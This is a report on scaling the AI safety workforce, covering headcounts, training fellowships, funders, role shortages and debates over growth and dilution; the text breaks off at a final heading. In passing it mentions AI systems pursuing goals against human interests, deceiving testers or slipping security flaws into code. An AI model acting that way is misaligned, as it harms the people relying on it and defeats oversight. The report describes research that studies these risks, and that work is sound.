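# Scaling the AI Safety Workforce and Screening Applicants for Motives

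## The AI safety workforce and how people enter it

AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes technical research, policy work, and the operations and management that support both. A few dozen people worked in the field full time in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Some of that growth came from public interest in AI, but much of it came from field-building, which means recruiting, training, connecting and funding people so that a field grows. The people who run, fund or judge training programmes now have to decide how fast to bring in newcomers, and whether to turn away applicants who mainly want status, money or a career step.

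### What the work is and who employs people to do it

These harms include terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own against human interests. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), sorts AI safety research into three groups. Researchers in the first group do no experiments. They try to identify harms before they occur, or propose rules for governing AI. Researchers in the second group study existing systems. They run evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical, or they do interpretability research, which examines a model's internal computations to explain its outputs. Researchers in the third group try to change the systems, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by finding ways for people to supervise a model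 that knows more than they do.

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. Training a model to write better code is capabilities research, while testing whether the model will slip security flaws into that code is safety research. The two need much the same skills and may well be done at the same company, and one result can serve both purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list this method among the ways to reduce harm, but it also makes a chatbot more useful and so easier to sell. The two kinds of work differ largely in their aim, which an outsider cannot tell from a job title. 80,000 Hours recommends safety work but reports that some critics think the field has done more harm than good so far, for instance by advertising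 AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development.

There is also disagreement about how broadly to define AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms, misinformation and breaches of privacy. They find that in practice many researchers and organisations use the term only for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Most of the programmes and funders described below lean towards this narrower use, as do the headcounts.

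Four kinds of employers hire people to work on AI safety. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have safety teams alongside their much larger capabilities teams. Nonprofits include METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep a model under control even if it is untrustworthy. Universities host research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments have set up bodies including the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

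### How many people do it

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated the size of the AI safety field by counting the people at each organisation. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) found about 400 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). About 300 did technical research and 100 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's September 2025 update put the total at about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* gives the first figure some support. It also estimated about 400 in January 2023, but its 90% confidence interval ran from 200 to 1,000, so these numbers are rough.

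For the update, McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to list roughly 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. McAleese then used each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work to make an informed guess at how many people there worked on safety. Readers soon found mistakes, such as Apart Research appearing twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

The two totals imply growth of about 40% a year, but that overstates how fast the field was hiring, because the later list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese missed the first time. The technical figures alone, 300 and 600, imply 26% a year, and the curve McAleese fitted to technical staff from 2010 to 2025 gives 21%. That curve is also unreliable, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had as many staff from its founding as it had in 2025, which inflates the early years.

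McAleese in effect counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. This leaves out academics who do the same research under another name, many Chinese institutes, and company researchers who spend part of their time on safety. McAleese also overcounted in places. The estimate included 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of advanced AI.

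Estimates differ most for the companies. McAleese credited OpenAI with 25 people, 15 technical and 10 in governance. OpenAI board member Zico Kolter described the company's safety teams in 2026, during the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and a live update from the trial gave the total in its headline, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Using 200 instead of 25 would raise McAleese's world total by about a sixth. Both figures could be right, because Kolter included teams that build guardrails into products and investigate particular problems, while McAleese looked for people working full time on a safety research agenda. On any definition, the companies' safety staff are a small minority. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the number of safety staff across the AI companies and concluded that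 they might fit on one transatlantic flight.

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* considers 1,100 a probable undercount and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot Impact's introductory courses have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the field had only 1,100 people, about nine in ten of them would have taken a BlueDot course, which is hard to believe. Even a few thousand is not many, since the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000. Nobody seems to have a good figure for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, looked for one that spring and listed it as missing data.

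### The usual route in

People in the field use "pipeline" to mean the sequence of courses, fellowships, grants and jobs through which a newcomer starts working in AI safety. A fellowship here is a fixed-term, usually paid placement in which the newcomer does a project under a mentor. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026, sets out the order in which to take such programs. Suppose a software engineer with five years' experience and no research background wants to become a technical safety researcher.

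She starts with BlueDot, which teaches short introductory courses on AI risk and what people can do about it. She takes two of them, spending five days on strategy and six on technical safety. The courses are easy to get into, and a certificate helps with later applications.

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a four- to five-week bootcamp in London that teaches engineers to build, train and analyze modern AI models. It pays for travel, accommodation and meals, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026). ARENA publishes its whole curriculum, so applicants who do not get a place can work through the same exercises at home. Many mentors in later programs assume that applicants know this material.

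She can now write the code but has never done research, so she applies to SPAR, which matches participants with mentors for remote projects of about three months. The work is part-time and unpaid, and she keeps her job while doing it. She needs a first solid result from SPAR, ideally a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, and may need more than one round to get it.

Once newcomers have written a paper, they apply for full-time placements. MATS, the largest and best known, brings fellows to Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks of research under mentors from AI companies and nonprofits. It offered its autumn 2026 cohort $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel (MATS, 2026). The AI company Anthropic runs a similar paid placement in safety research, the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fellows who produce good work are ready to apply for research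 jobs. For those who need more time, BlueDot and the funder Coefficient Giving offer transition grants that pay living costs while they study or finish a project.

Taken back to back, these stages last about 32 weeks, but the guide says the move takes a year or more in the median case. Waiting for applications to open explains part of the difference. Larkin notes that most programmes recruit once or twice a year and keep applications open only briefly.

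Few careers follow this sequence neatly. A machine-learning researcher with several publications can go straight to MATS or to a job, and a physicist may need the coding training but not the research practice. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 essay by Asya Bergal, includes the histories of several people, among them Marius Hobbhahn. He received a book on the dangers of superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning to prepare himself. In 2022 he began safety research on the side with a small grant. He paused his doctorate to join MATS in early 2023, then founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception.

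GovAI, IAPS, Horizon and others run fellowships for people entering policy, and the Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists. People who want to run organisations or programmes have far fewer options, although those jobs are among the hardest to fill.

### Who pays

All the programmes on the engineer's route are free for participants. AI companies pay their own safety staff and fellows, and governments pay for their institutes. Most of the remaining funding comes from philanthropy, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies well over half of that. Smaller funders include Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund.

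Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team ("capacity-building" is the funder's term for field-building). The team has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly with AI in mind. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot, university groups, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where many safety organisations share offices. 80,000 Hours is also a grantee, so its enthusiasm for field-building comes from an organisation partly funded by field-building grants. A single programme can be cheap by comparison. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, an entry copied from the funder's grant records, lists about $1 million to ARENA in January 2025.

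Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

### Two linked decisions

Anyone who runs or funds a programme has to decide how fast it should grow and how strongly to prefer people who want safer AI for its own sake over those who mainly want pay, status or a line on a CV. When the field had a few hundred people, selecting for motive hardly needed a procedure. Another of Bergal's subjects, a student called Max, had at least met everyone who made him an offer. At a small retreat in 2022, he got talking to someone who offered him a teaching post at a bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. That led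 to an internship at Redwood Research, and a person he came to know during the internship later offered him a job.

Few applicants can now expect that. Constellation and Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 research fellows and 300 others in 2026. That is about twice McAleese's count of the whole field a year earlier, although some people take more than one fellowship and not all of them stay in the field. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts the number of rejections in the hundreds for each fellowship, and sometimes in the thousands. The Anthropic Fellows Program drew over 2,000 applications for a single cohort in autumn 2025. Reading that many applications for fifteen minutes each would take one person 500 hours, or three months of work, and would still leave little time to judge each applicant's motives.

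Funders are short-staffed too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct over $100 million, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for the funder's AI teams. To keep up, Coefficient Giving now requires approval from only one person besides the investigator for a typical grant. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

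More money also changes who applies. MATS now offers a residency for independent researchers at $155,000 to $285,000 a year, a salary that would interest many people with no particular concern about AI risk. Screening for motive therefore becomes more important just as selectors know less about each applicant. Programmes could counter this by spending some of the new money on longer interviews and more reviewers, and a fellowship lets mentors watch someone work for three months. But mentors need time to observe fellows closely, and a programme that adds places faster than it adds mentors will learn less about each fellow than it used to.

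## Finding out which people are scarce

In 2026, AI safety employers complained that they could not find enough people, while the field's training programmes rejected nearly all applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, but estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026. It also found that many programmes admit fewer people than they have room for. These findings can all be true if most applicants want the same kind of job at the same level of experience, while employers struggle to fill jobs of a different kind or level.

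That review's author had been around the field for four months. The review draws on about three years of published material and five interviews with senior operations staff. Its acceptance rates come from the author's own count, which was still unpublished. Much of the other evidence comes from MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, so the review has the most evidence about the jobs those two organisations know best.

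### How a shortage and mass rejection can coexist

A 3% acceptance rate is a share of applications, and one person may send several, so an applicant's chance of getting in somewhere can be higher than 3%. If every fellowship accepted 3% of applications, 2,250 fellows would mean 75,000 applications. If the average applicant applied to five programmes (a guess), those applications would come from 15,000 people, and only about 15% of them would get in somewhere.

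A lack of supervisors explains more of the puzzle. An organisation with five senior researchers, each with time to supervise two juniors, has ten junior places. If 40 of its 400 applicants are good enough, it has to reject 30 of them. Another 100 good applicants would only mean 100 more rejections, whereas one more senior researcher would do her own work and open two junior places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and found something similar. Their organisations have so few experienced researchers that they take only juniors who can contribute with little supervision.

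Empty places are harder to explain. The review tentatively attributes those on policy fellowships to a shortage of applicants who meet the basic requirements. But it also notes that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later performance, and that selectors have very little time for each application, so some places may be empty because selectors missed good applicants. Recruiting more widely would address a shortage of qualified applicants, but a programme that overlooks good ones needs to read its applications better.

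### An employer with money and too few people

METR is the best-documented case of an employer that says a lack of staff limits it more than a lack of money. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in summer 2026 that METR would like to be many times larger and could raise the funds. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of that article, reports that METR has 35 people and advertises salaries of up to $503,000. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the staff shortage limits how many questions METR can study, particularly about how models reason internally, and that he would be glad to see the whole field grow tenfold.

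METR's job advertisements partly support Barnes. In 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. Its December 2025 advertisement, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, offered $250,000 to $450,000, and a $21,000 bonus to anyone who referred a successful candidate. By March 2026 the range in *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) was $285,548 to $503,116. The job titles differ slightly, but the bottom of the range rose by roughly 80% and the top by 38% in about two years. An employer that keeps raising its offer and still has vacancies probably can't find enough people it would accept.

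METR may also be losing the people it needs to richer employers. Chris Painter, its president, said that its salaries are close to those at AI companies but come without shares. Anthropic has since gone public in what Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls a blockbuster listing, so the shares a researcher would give up may now be worth a great deal. METR is a nonprofit and cannot offer equity. It also refuses money from the leading AI companies and their employees, to protect its independence. Painter thinks clear regulation would persuade more company staff to move, which suggests that some of the people METR needs exist but currently prefer to work elsewhere.

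How long an advertisement stays up is weaker evidence. The March research post was still on a job board in mid-June, but METR has taken research applications on a rolling basis, and one advertisement may lead to several hires. METR's *Director of Operations* (2025) is better evidence because it advertises a single job. METR posted it in August 2025, and it was still on the board more than eight months later, although job boards sometimes keep listings for filled jobs.

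The shortage also depends on METR's standards. Candidates can face a coding test, take-home tasks, several interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, according to METR's *Careers* page. When Barnes says that people are scarce, she means people who would pass this process. Some of them already work in AI safety. Someone involved in METR's hiring has said that only two or three of its staff came from full-time technical safety jobs, but a critic who read the staff list recognised about half the names as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. If METR hires someone from another safety organisation, it moves the shortage there instead of reducing it.

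### Shortages by role

The sources agree most about the shortage of senior researchers, who supervise juniors and do research that juniors cannot. Research managers are even scarcer. They keep projects on course and help researchers develop, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that they don't need to be outstanding researchers themselves.

People disagree about how much research background a manager needs. In 2025 someone who had struggled to get into the field after a pre-university fellowship asked about two dozen people in and around AI safety organisations what was missing. Most agreed that the entry routes produced researchers, while the worst shortages were in other roles. Of more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three were for people who did not want to do research, and each accepted at most 2% of applicants. The newcomer also concluded that employers give alumni of research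 fellowships an outsized advantage over experienced managers from other industries, even for management jobs. A hiring manager in the field replied that he would still choose the alumnus, because he could train a researcher to manage people adequately but could not give a professional manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. His argument is plausible for jobs leading a research team, but much less so for jobs running finance or events.

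The same split exists in operations. Organisations can usually hire lawyers and accountants from outside the field, but posts such as programme manager or chief of staff are much harder to fill because organisations want someone who knows AI safety well. According to the review, employers want people who are both experienced and committed, but the market offers committed juniors and experienced people with no particular commitment. A good head of operations may allow an organisation to take on several more researchers, so an unfilled senior post can limit how much research it does.

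Programme organisers spoke to about 30 senior leaders in the six months to spring 2026. They heard that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five qualified ones. The organisers were about to open a residency for generalists (people who run projects, programmes and organisations), so they had a reason to stress the gap. They also defined "qualified" to include strong commitment to the mission and knowledge of AI safety as well as general competence. An excellent hospital administrator who knows nothing about AI safety would be unqualified, so part of the shortage comes from the employers' own requirements.

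Interviews in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 organisation leaders and recruiters gave mixed evidence on whether suitable candidates are scarce. One organisation received 670 applications for one special-projects job, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. But another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most of the professionals had come forward after an earlier article by the same interviewers, so they are probably more dissatisfied than average. In the earlier round of interviews, the leader of a small research organisation said that operations hiring was no longer a problem there, because a referral had filled the last vacancy.

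Field-builders seem rare partly because of where employers look. The review says there are almost no pools of experienced candidates outside AI safety, apart from the organisers of effective altruism groups. When a reader questioned this, the review's author replied that such people exist but are hard to find because few have "fieldbuilding" in their job titles. Another reader still objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have organised people for decades and have tens of thousands doing this work. On either view, the difficulty is in finding candidates, and a good recruiter could reduce it without training anybody.

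The evidence on whether founders and leaders are scarce is mostly anecdotal. In a 2024 survey, people who coordinate the effective altruism movement rated leadership and strategy as the most valuable skills to recruit, but the survey did not separate AI safety from other causes. The review's author guesses that founders start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year, and found no incubator that had published evidence of a lack of promising founders. There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. A shortage of leaders can also go unnoticed, because when a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of duty, and the job is no longer listed as vacant.

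There is better evidence of a shortage of grantmakers, since funders say openly that they leave promising projects unexamined. They have been hiring quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. People disagree about who can do the job. 80,000 Hours describes grantmaking as a job people reach after building expertise in a field. But Julian Hazell joined Coefficient Giving straight from graduate school, and a colleague there wrote that even junior grantmakers could help develop its strategy. Critics object that the people funding policy work have seldom done any. Recruiting more experienced grantmakers would address that criticism, but it would also take senior people from research and policy, where they are already scarce.

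The review's author is least sure about policy. The best public source on what policy employers want dates from 2023, and newer, unpublished data suggest a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical with policy knowledge. About 15 to 20 fellowships train perhaps several hundred people a year. But this worldwide total is a poor guide to whether an employer in Brussels can hire, because many jobs require living in a particular capital, holding the right citizenship or security clearance, or having a law or policy degree.

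New laws could also create a shortage of auditors. Massachusetts legislators are considering a bill that would require annual audits of AI companies' safety practices and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to do this work. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Placing six auditors at each of six companies would take 36 people, about as many as METR's entire staff. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for audits, thinks the difficulty is serious but not insurmountable. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is helping to write a federal bill, wants the government to do some of the auditing while private capacity grows.

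Security specialists are in demand at both companies and nonprofits. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' board called for information security skills, but very few programmes train people for these jobs. One new source of demand is METR, which now places researchers inside AI companies to investigate incidents, according to its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. The salary was $402,048 to $578,583, according to *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile blog post by Ottenheimer (2026). The top of that range is 15% above METR's highest research salary from March. It is unclear whether the demand will last, since AI models are becoming good at finding and fixing security flaws.

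### Whether AI reduces the need for junior researchers

Anyone who trains juniors now is betting that employers will still want them when they finish. Teichman's interviews suggest that employers already lean towards more senior people because of recent progress in AI, and will need fewer and fewer juniors. Juniors often begin by writing code and running experiments that someone senior has specified, and AI models have become very good at this.

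METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend held, the time horizon would reach 480 hours, roughly the work in a 12-week fellowship, in about 15 months. A newcomer who takes a first course today may well need that long to get a job.

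However, a fellowship project is not a checkable task, and models do worse when success is hard to define. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding or mathematics problems because a computer can mark the answers, but they have no comparable way to mark a choice of research direction, and the researcher may wait years to learn whether it was right.

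AI therefore seems likely to take over the junior work that a senior can specify and check, but not the work of deciding what is worth doing. A programme could respond by selecting for and teaching research judgment, and spending less time on coding. Stopping junior training altogether would be riskier, because people usually acquire judgment by doing junior work first, and today's fellows are the obvious source of senior researchers in five years. That argument matters little to people who expect the decisive period for AI to come before then.

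Another reply is that much useful work is not research. Someone has to run the organisations, decide on grants, and persuade legislators to adopt a policy. The organisers of the generalist residency believe the field has more good technical and policy ideas than people able to carry them out. They also see smaller returns from each additional researcher, especially outside the top tenth, and think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. The last point is the least certain, since AI can also draft contracts and sort applications. But a model cannot yet take a director's responsibility for an organisation. On this view, a programme with money for 20 more places should consider giving them to future managers.

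### How to diagnose a shortage

Employers nearly always say yes when a funder asks whether they are short of people. Five narrower questions give better answers, provided the funder asks them separately for each role and level of experience. An average across junior researchers and operations directors would hide how scarcity differs between them.

The first step is to count vacancies, meaning jobs for which an employer has money and would hire immediately. These include jobs that a colleague is reluctantly covering. The count leaves out jobs that an employer would merely like to have, because an employer can want those without committing any money.

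Time to hire should be measured from the day the employer opens the job to the day someone accepts it, and the sample should include unfilled jobs. If five of eight vacancies took 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 months to fill and the other three are still open after nine months, the median is three months for the filled jobs but four and a half for all eight. Recording when the eventual hire applied also helps. If she applied in the first week and the employer took five months to decide, the employer has a slow hiring process, not a shortage of candidates.

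The next question is how many offers candidates refused, and why. If several refused over pay, shares or location, suitable people exist but the terms do not attract them, so a new training programme would do little good. When an employer has interviewed 30 people and made no offers, the problem is either the pool of applicants or the hiring standard.

To measure mentor capacity, organisers need to count the hours mentors have for supervision. They can ask each senior researcher how many juniors they supervise and how many more they could supervise well. If mentors have no room for more, extra junior places will lower the quality of supervision for everyone. If mentors have room and the programme still has empty places, the organisers should look at how they recruit and select applicants.

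The quality of the best rejected applicants is the most informative measure, and probably the one that programmes examine least. A programme can take its ten highest-ranked rejections and its ten lowest-ranked admissions, remove the names and decisions, and ask an experienced researcher who was not on the panel to rank all twenty. If the researcher cannot tell the two groups apart, the programme is short of places and could grow somewhat without lowering its standard. If the rejected applicants are clearly weaker, adding places would mean admitting weaker fellows. Judgments based on written applications predict performance poorly, so the programme should also check a year later what the ten rejected people went on to do.

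Suppose an employer has been trying to hire an operations director for eight months and has made no offers to its 300 applicants. The best person it rejected had run a hospital department well but knew little about AI. Training more junior researchers would not help this employer. It must either keep waiting or hire her and teach her the field. Some people who hire for such roles say a competent senior professional can learn enough in weeks, while others think this is far too optimistic without a lot of individual mentoring.

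## Deciding how fast to grow

A programme that knows which people are scarce still has to choose how many to bring in each year, and it can now grow very quickly. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, December 2026) describes a two-week programme in San Francisco for people who want to found AI safety organisations. The organisers decided to launch it about a week after hearing they had funding. The first two days of advertising brought five sign-ups, three of them spam. A few days later they had 30 participants and were turning others away. They were delighted with the group, but they had only days to vet it, and they found recruiting and vetting the hardest part.

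### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving set out the main argument for rapid growth in March 2026. Suppose a researcher spends the next few months persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for the rest of his career, instead of doing her own research. If he agrees, the field gains decades of his work in exchange for a few months of hers, and she nearly doubles what she achieves in her lifetime. People in the field call this the multiplier effect. Bergal concludes that many of the extra staff whom Apollo, Redwood, METR and similar organisations are now hiring would do more good by founding or helping to lead field-building organisations.

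Bergal says the argument depends on how valuable the researcher's own work would have been and how easily the researcher can persuade equally talented people. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told Bergal that field-building has gone quite well so far, but that he doesn't know how many researchers would be capable of it.

The argument also assumes that the friend would not have entered the field anyway. If he would have joined six months later, the recruiter has gained six months of his work instead of a career. The people Bergal interviewed describe both cases. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A careers call with 80,000 Hours had encouraged him to find out more about safety work first. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks he would probably have entered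 the field without his grant and fellowship, but that they made him useful much sooner. Bergal chose the interviewees partly for their success, so we can't infer from their stories which case is more common.

In 2023, Bergal's team also surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named an effective altruism conference. Only 2% named MATS, which was then quite new.

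Bergal acknowledges weaknesses in these data. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and respondents who knew that a funder was asking may have thought first of that funder's grantees. The answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. The sample also left out people who joined a university group and then went into banking or capabilities research, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

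People can also name an influence they didn't need. Sixty percent of the 329 respondents is about 197 people. If three quarters of them would have done this work anyway, the programmes added about 49 people, or 15% of the sample. If only one quarter would have, they added about 148, or 45%. Field-building has probably changed many careers, but we can't tell from the survey whether the true figure is nearer 15% or 45%.

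### Keeping up with the companies

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argues that the field has grown too slowly. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) reports that applications were growing 80% a year from would-be fellows and 120% a year from mentors, while the number of trained researchers at work grew only 25% a year. Kidd wants the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 25% a year, it would grow only about sixfold in that time. Tenfold growth would require 33% a year, and hundredfold growth would require 78%.

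Kidd contrasts this with the leading AI companies, which grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution, while grantmakers sometimes deliberately held young safety organisations back. After three years, a company that doubles every year is eight times its original size, while a field growing at 25% a year has about doubled. A reader of Bergal's essay adds that Anthropic's staff will probably make large donations soon, which would leave plenty of money but too few good people to spend it on. Because programmes take time to set up, the reader would start now.

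Kidd runs a training programme and acknowledges the conflict of interest. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied under Kidd's essay that the companies' growth was bad for the world and so a poor model to copy. Kidd agreed that the growth was bad, but thought it was also bad for safety work to fall behind. Another commenter pointed out that a start-up learns from its customers whether it is useful, whereas a safety nonprofit mostly learns what funders and AI companies think of it and whether it is fashionable in the Bay Area. A company that hires too fast will therefore probably find out, while a safety organisation could spend years on research that reduces no risk and still get its grants renewed.

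### Whether newcomers dilute the field

Kidd partly blames the field's caution on an influential 2022 memo against "mass movement building", which warned that such growth would dilute the field, lowering its average quality or focus. Kidd does not name the memo's author, and the memo does not seem to be public. Kidd answered similar criticism in May 2023, in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*. Critics said that fast-growing programmes trained more researchers than the field had jobs for, supplied people to capabilities research, and filled the field with newcomers who were naive or simply adopted their mentors' opinions.

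MATS accepted that these were real problems. On jobs, it replied that three of its alumni had already started teams or organisations that could employ others. To discourage deference, it required each participant, one month into the main programme, to write a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how the work would help.

By 2025 Kidd claimed not to understand the worry about dilution. If introductory courses attract many weak candidates, grantmakers and later programmes such as ARENA and MATS can reject them. Forum moderators can make weak posts less visible, and as a last resort funders can cut their grants. Kidd also thinks growth could be worthwhile even if average quality falls. Suppose each of 100 people does 10 units of useful work a year, and 100 newcomers join who do 4 units each. The average falls from 10 to 7, but the total rises from 1,000 to 1,400. The total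 would drop below 1,000 only if the newcomers reduced the original group's output by more than 40%.

Several commenters described how newcomers could do such harm. Skilled people have to spend time filtering applications, and they miss more good ones as the pile grows. Beginners also learn from their peers, so weaker members can spoil a local group for a promising student before she applies to MATS. Habryka thinks the filters will get worse because rejected applicants will learn to get past them.

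One commenter compared the danger to "Eternal September". Regular users of Usenet, an early internet discussion network, could teach its customs to the students who arrived each September, but not to the constant stream of newcomers that began in 1993. How much teaching a field has to do depends on how fast it grows. If it grows by a fraction g in a year and nobody leaves, newcomers make up g/(1 + g) of the field at the end of the year. At 25% growth, there are four experienced people for each newcomer. If the field doubles, there is one, and if it triples, there are two newcomers for each experienced person. The 2,300 or so people whom fellowships expect to train in 2026 would make up 43% of the field if they all joined 3,000 existing staff. Nobody knows how fast a field can grow before it stops passing on what it has learned, but the answer must depend on how much time its experienced members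 spend teaching.

MATS provides some direct evidence, though people disagree about what it means. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and Kidd reports that fellows' coding scores, mentor ratings and job placements improved. Habryka says the typical fellow has been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejects that figure. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had slipped slightly. The earlier cohort had more very impressive people but also more very incompetent ones. Most fellows in the later cohort were worried about AI risk, but some had apparently never thought much about it.

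Kidd and Habryka are partly measuring different things. Kidd agrees that many mentors now care mainly about skill in carrying out machine-learning research, and thinks this is good. The evidence from MATS gives little reason to fear a decline in technical skill. Some of it, all anecdotal, suggests that a larger programme takes in more people with little interest in AI safety.

A field can also grow without making each organisation larger. *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) argued that safety organisations should stay small because they lose focus when they grow beyond what their research managers can handle. Redwood had shrunk partly because it could not find or train enough research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), during a long hiring freeze, took on five people as soon as one new research lead joined. Kidd would therefore add teams as quickly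 as the field can produce people to lead them. Kidd also thought that people who carry out research need not share the field's aims as closely as those who lead it. If so, a programme can grow faster when it trains engineers than when it trains future leaders.

### Growth and defence

Habryka's own essay, *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026), includes a story about a scientist whose new theory makes progress on the hardest questions of her day. Many students, professors and company researchers join her field. Each adds to its ability to solve problems, but not to its ability to resist the incentives of academic life. Weaker researchers discover that they can publish flashy results on easier, related problems, and others copy them for the money and status. The scientist dislikes conflict and doesn't think it is her job to stop them. Twenty years later, careerists have overrun the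 field, most of the early scientists have left for industry, and the original problems remain unsolved.

Habryka made the story up, so it illustrates a danger without showing how often it occurs. A commenter noticed that his invented examples end worse than his historical ones. The Roman peace eventually failed, for instance, but many people lived better lives while it lasted. The commenter also thought that later scientists would probably keep using a theory as good as the one in the story, even if careerists slowed its development.

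Habryka does not oppose all growth, but he wants people who gather money and followers for a good cause to plan beforehand how they will protect what they build. He believes AI safety has not done this. He estimates that more than half of the field's people, weighted by talent, work at the leading AI companies, so the field's opinions about how hard the problem is tend to follow the companies' interests. He thinks it might have been better for several existing fields to study AI risk separately. They would probably have done it less well, but no single interest could easily have captured them all.

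Another commenter objected that Habryka had this backwards, because coordinated groups are usually harder to capture. Spanish conquerors exploited rivalries between the peoples of the Americas, and Persia paid Greek cities to fight one another. Habryka replied that AI safety lacks this kind of coordination. He described it as a loose movement that follows whoever has the most prestige at the time, and that attracts a great deal of money and talent even though nobody can decide who belongs to it or speaks for it. He would be happier if the field had grown less or had stronger institutions, such as formal membership.

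Both think that a well-organised group can defend itself, so they agree more than it first appears. The safe pace of growth therefore depends on how good the field is at noticing and stopping bad work. A funder who accepts Habryka's argument could still pay for growth if it spent some of the money on independent review of research it had already funded.

### Recruits who go on to build AI

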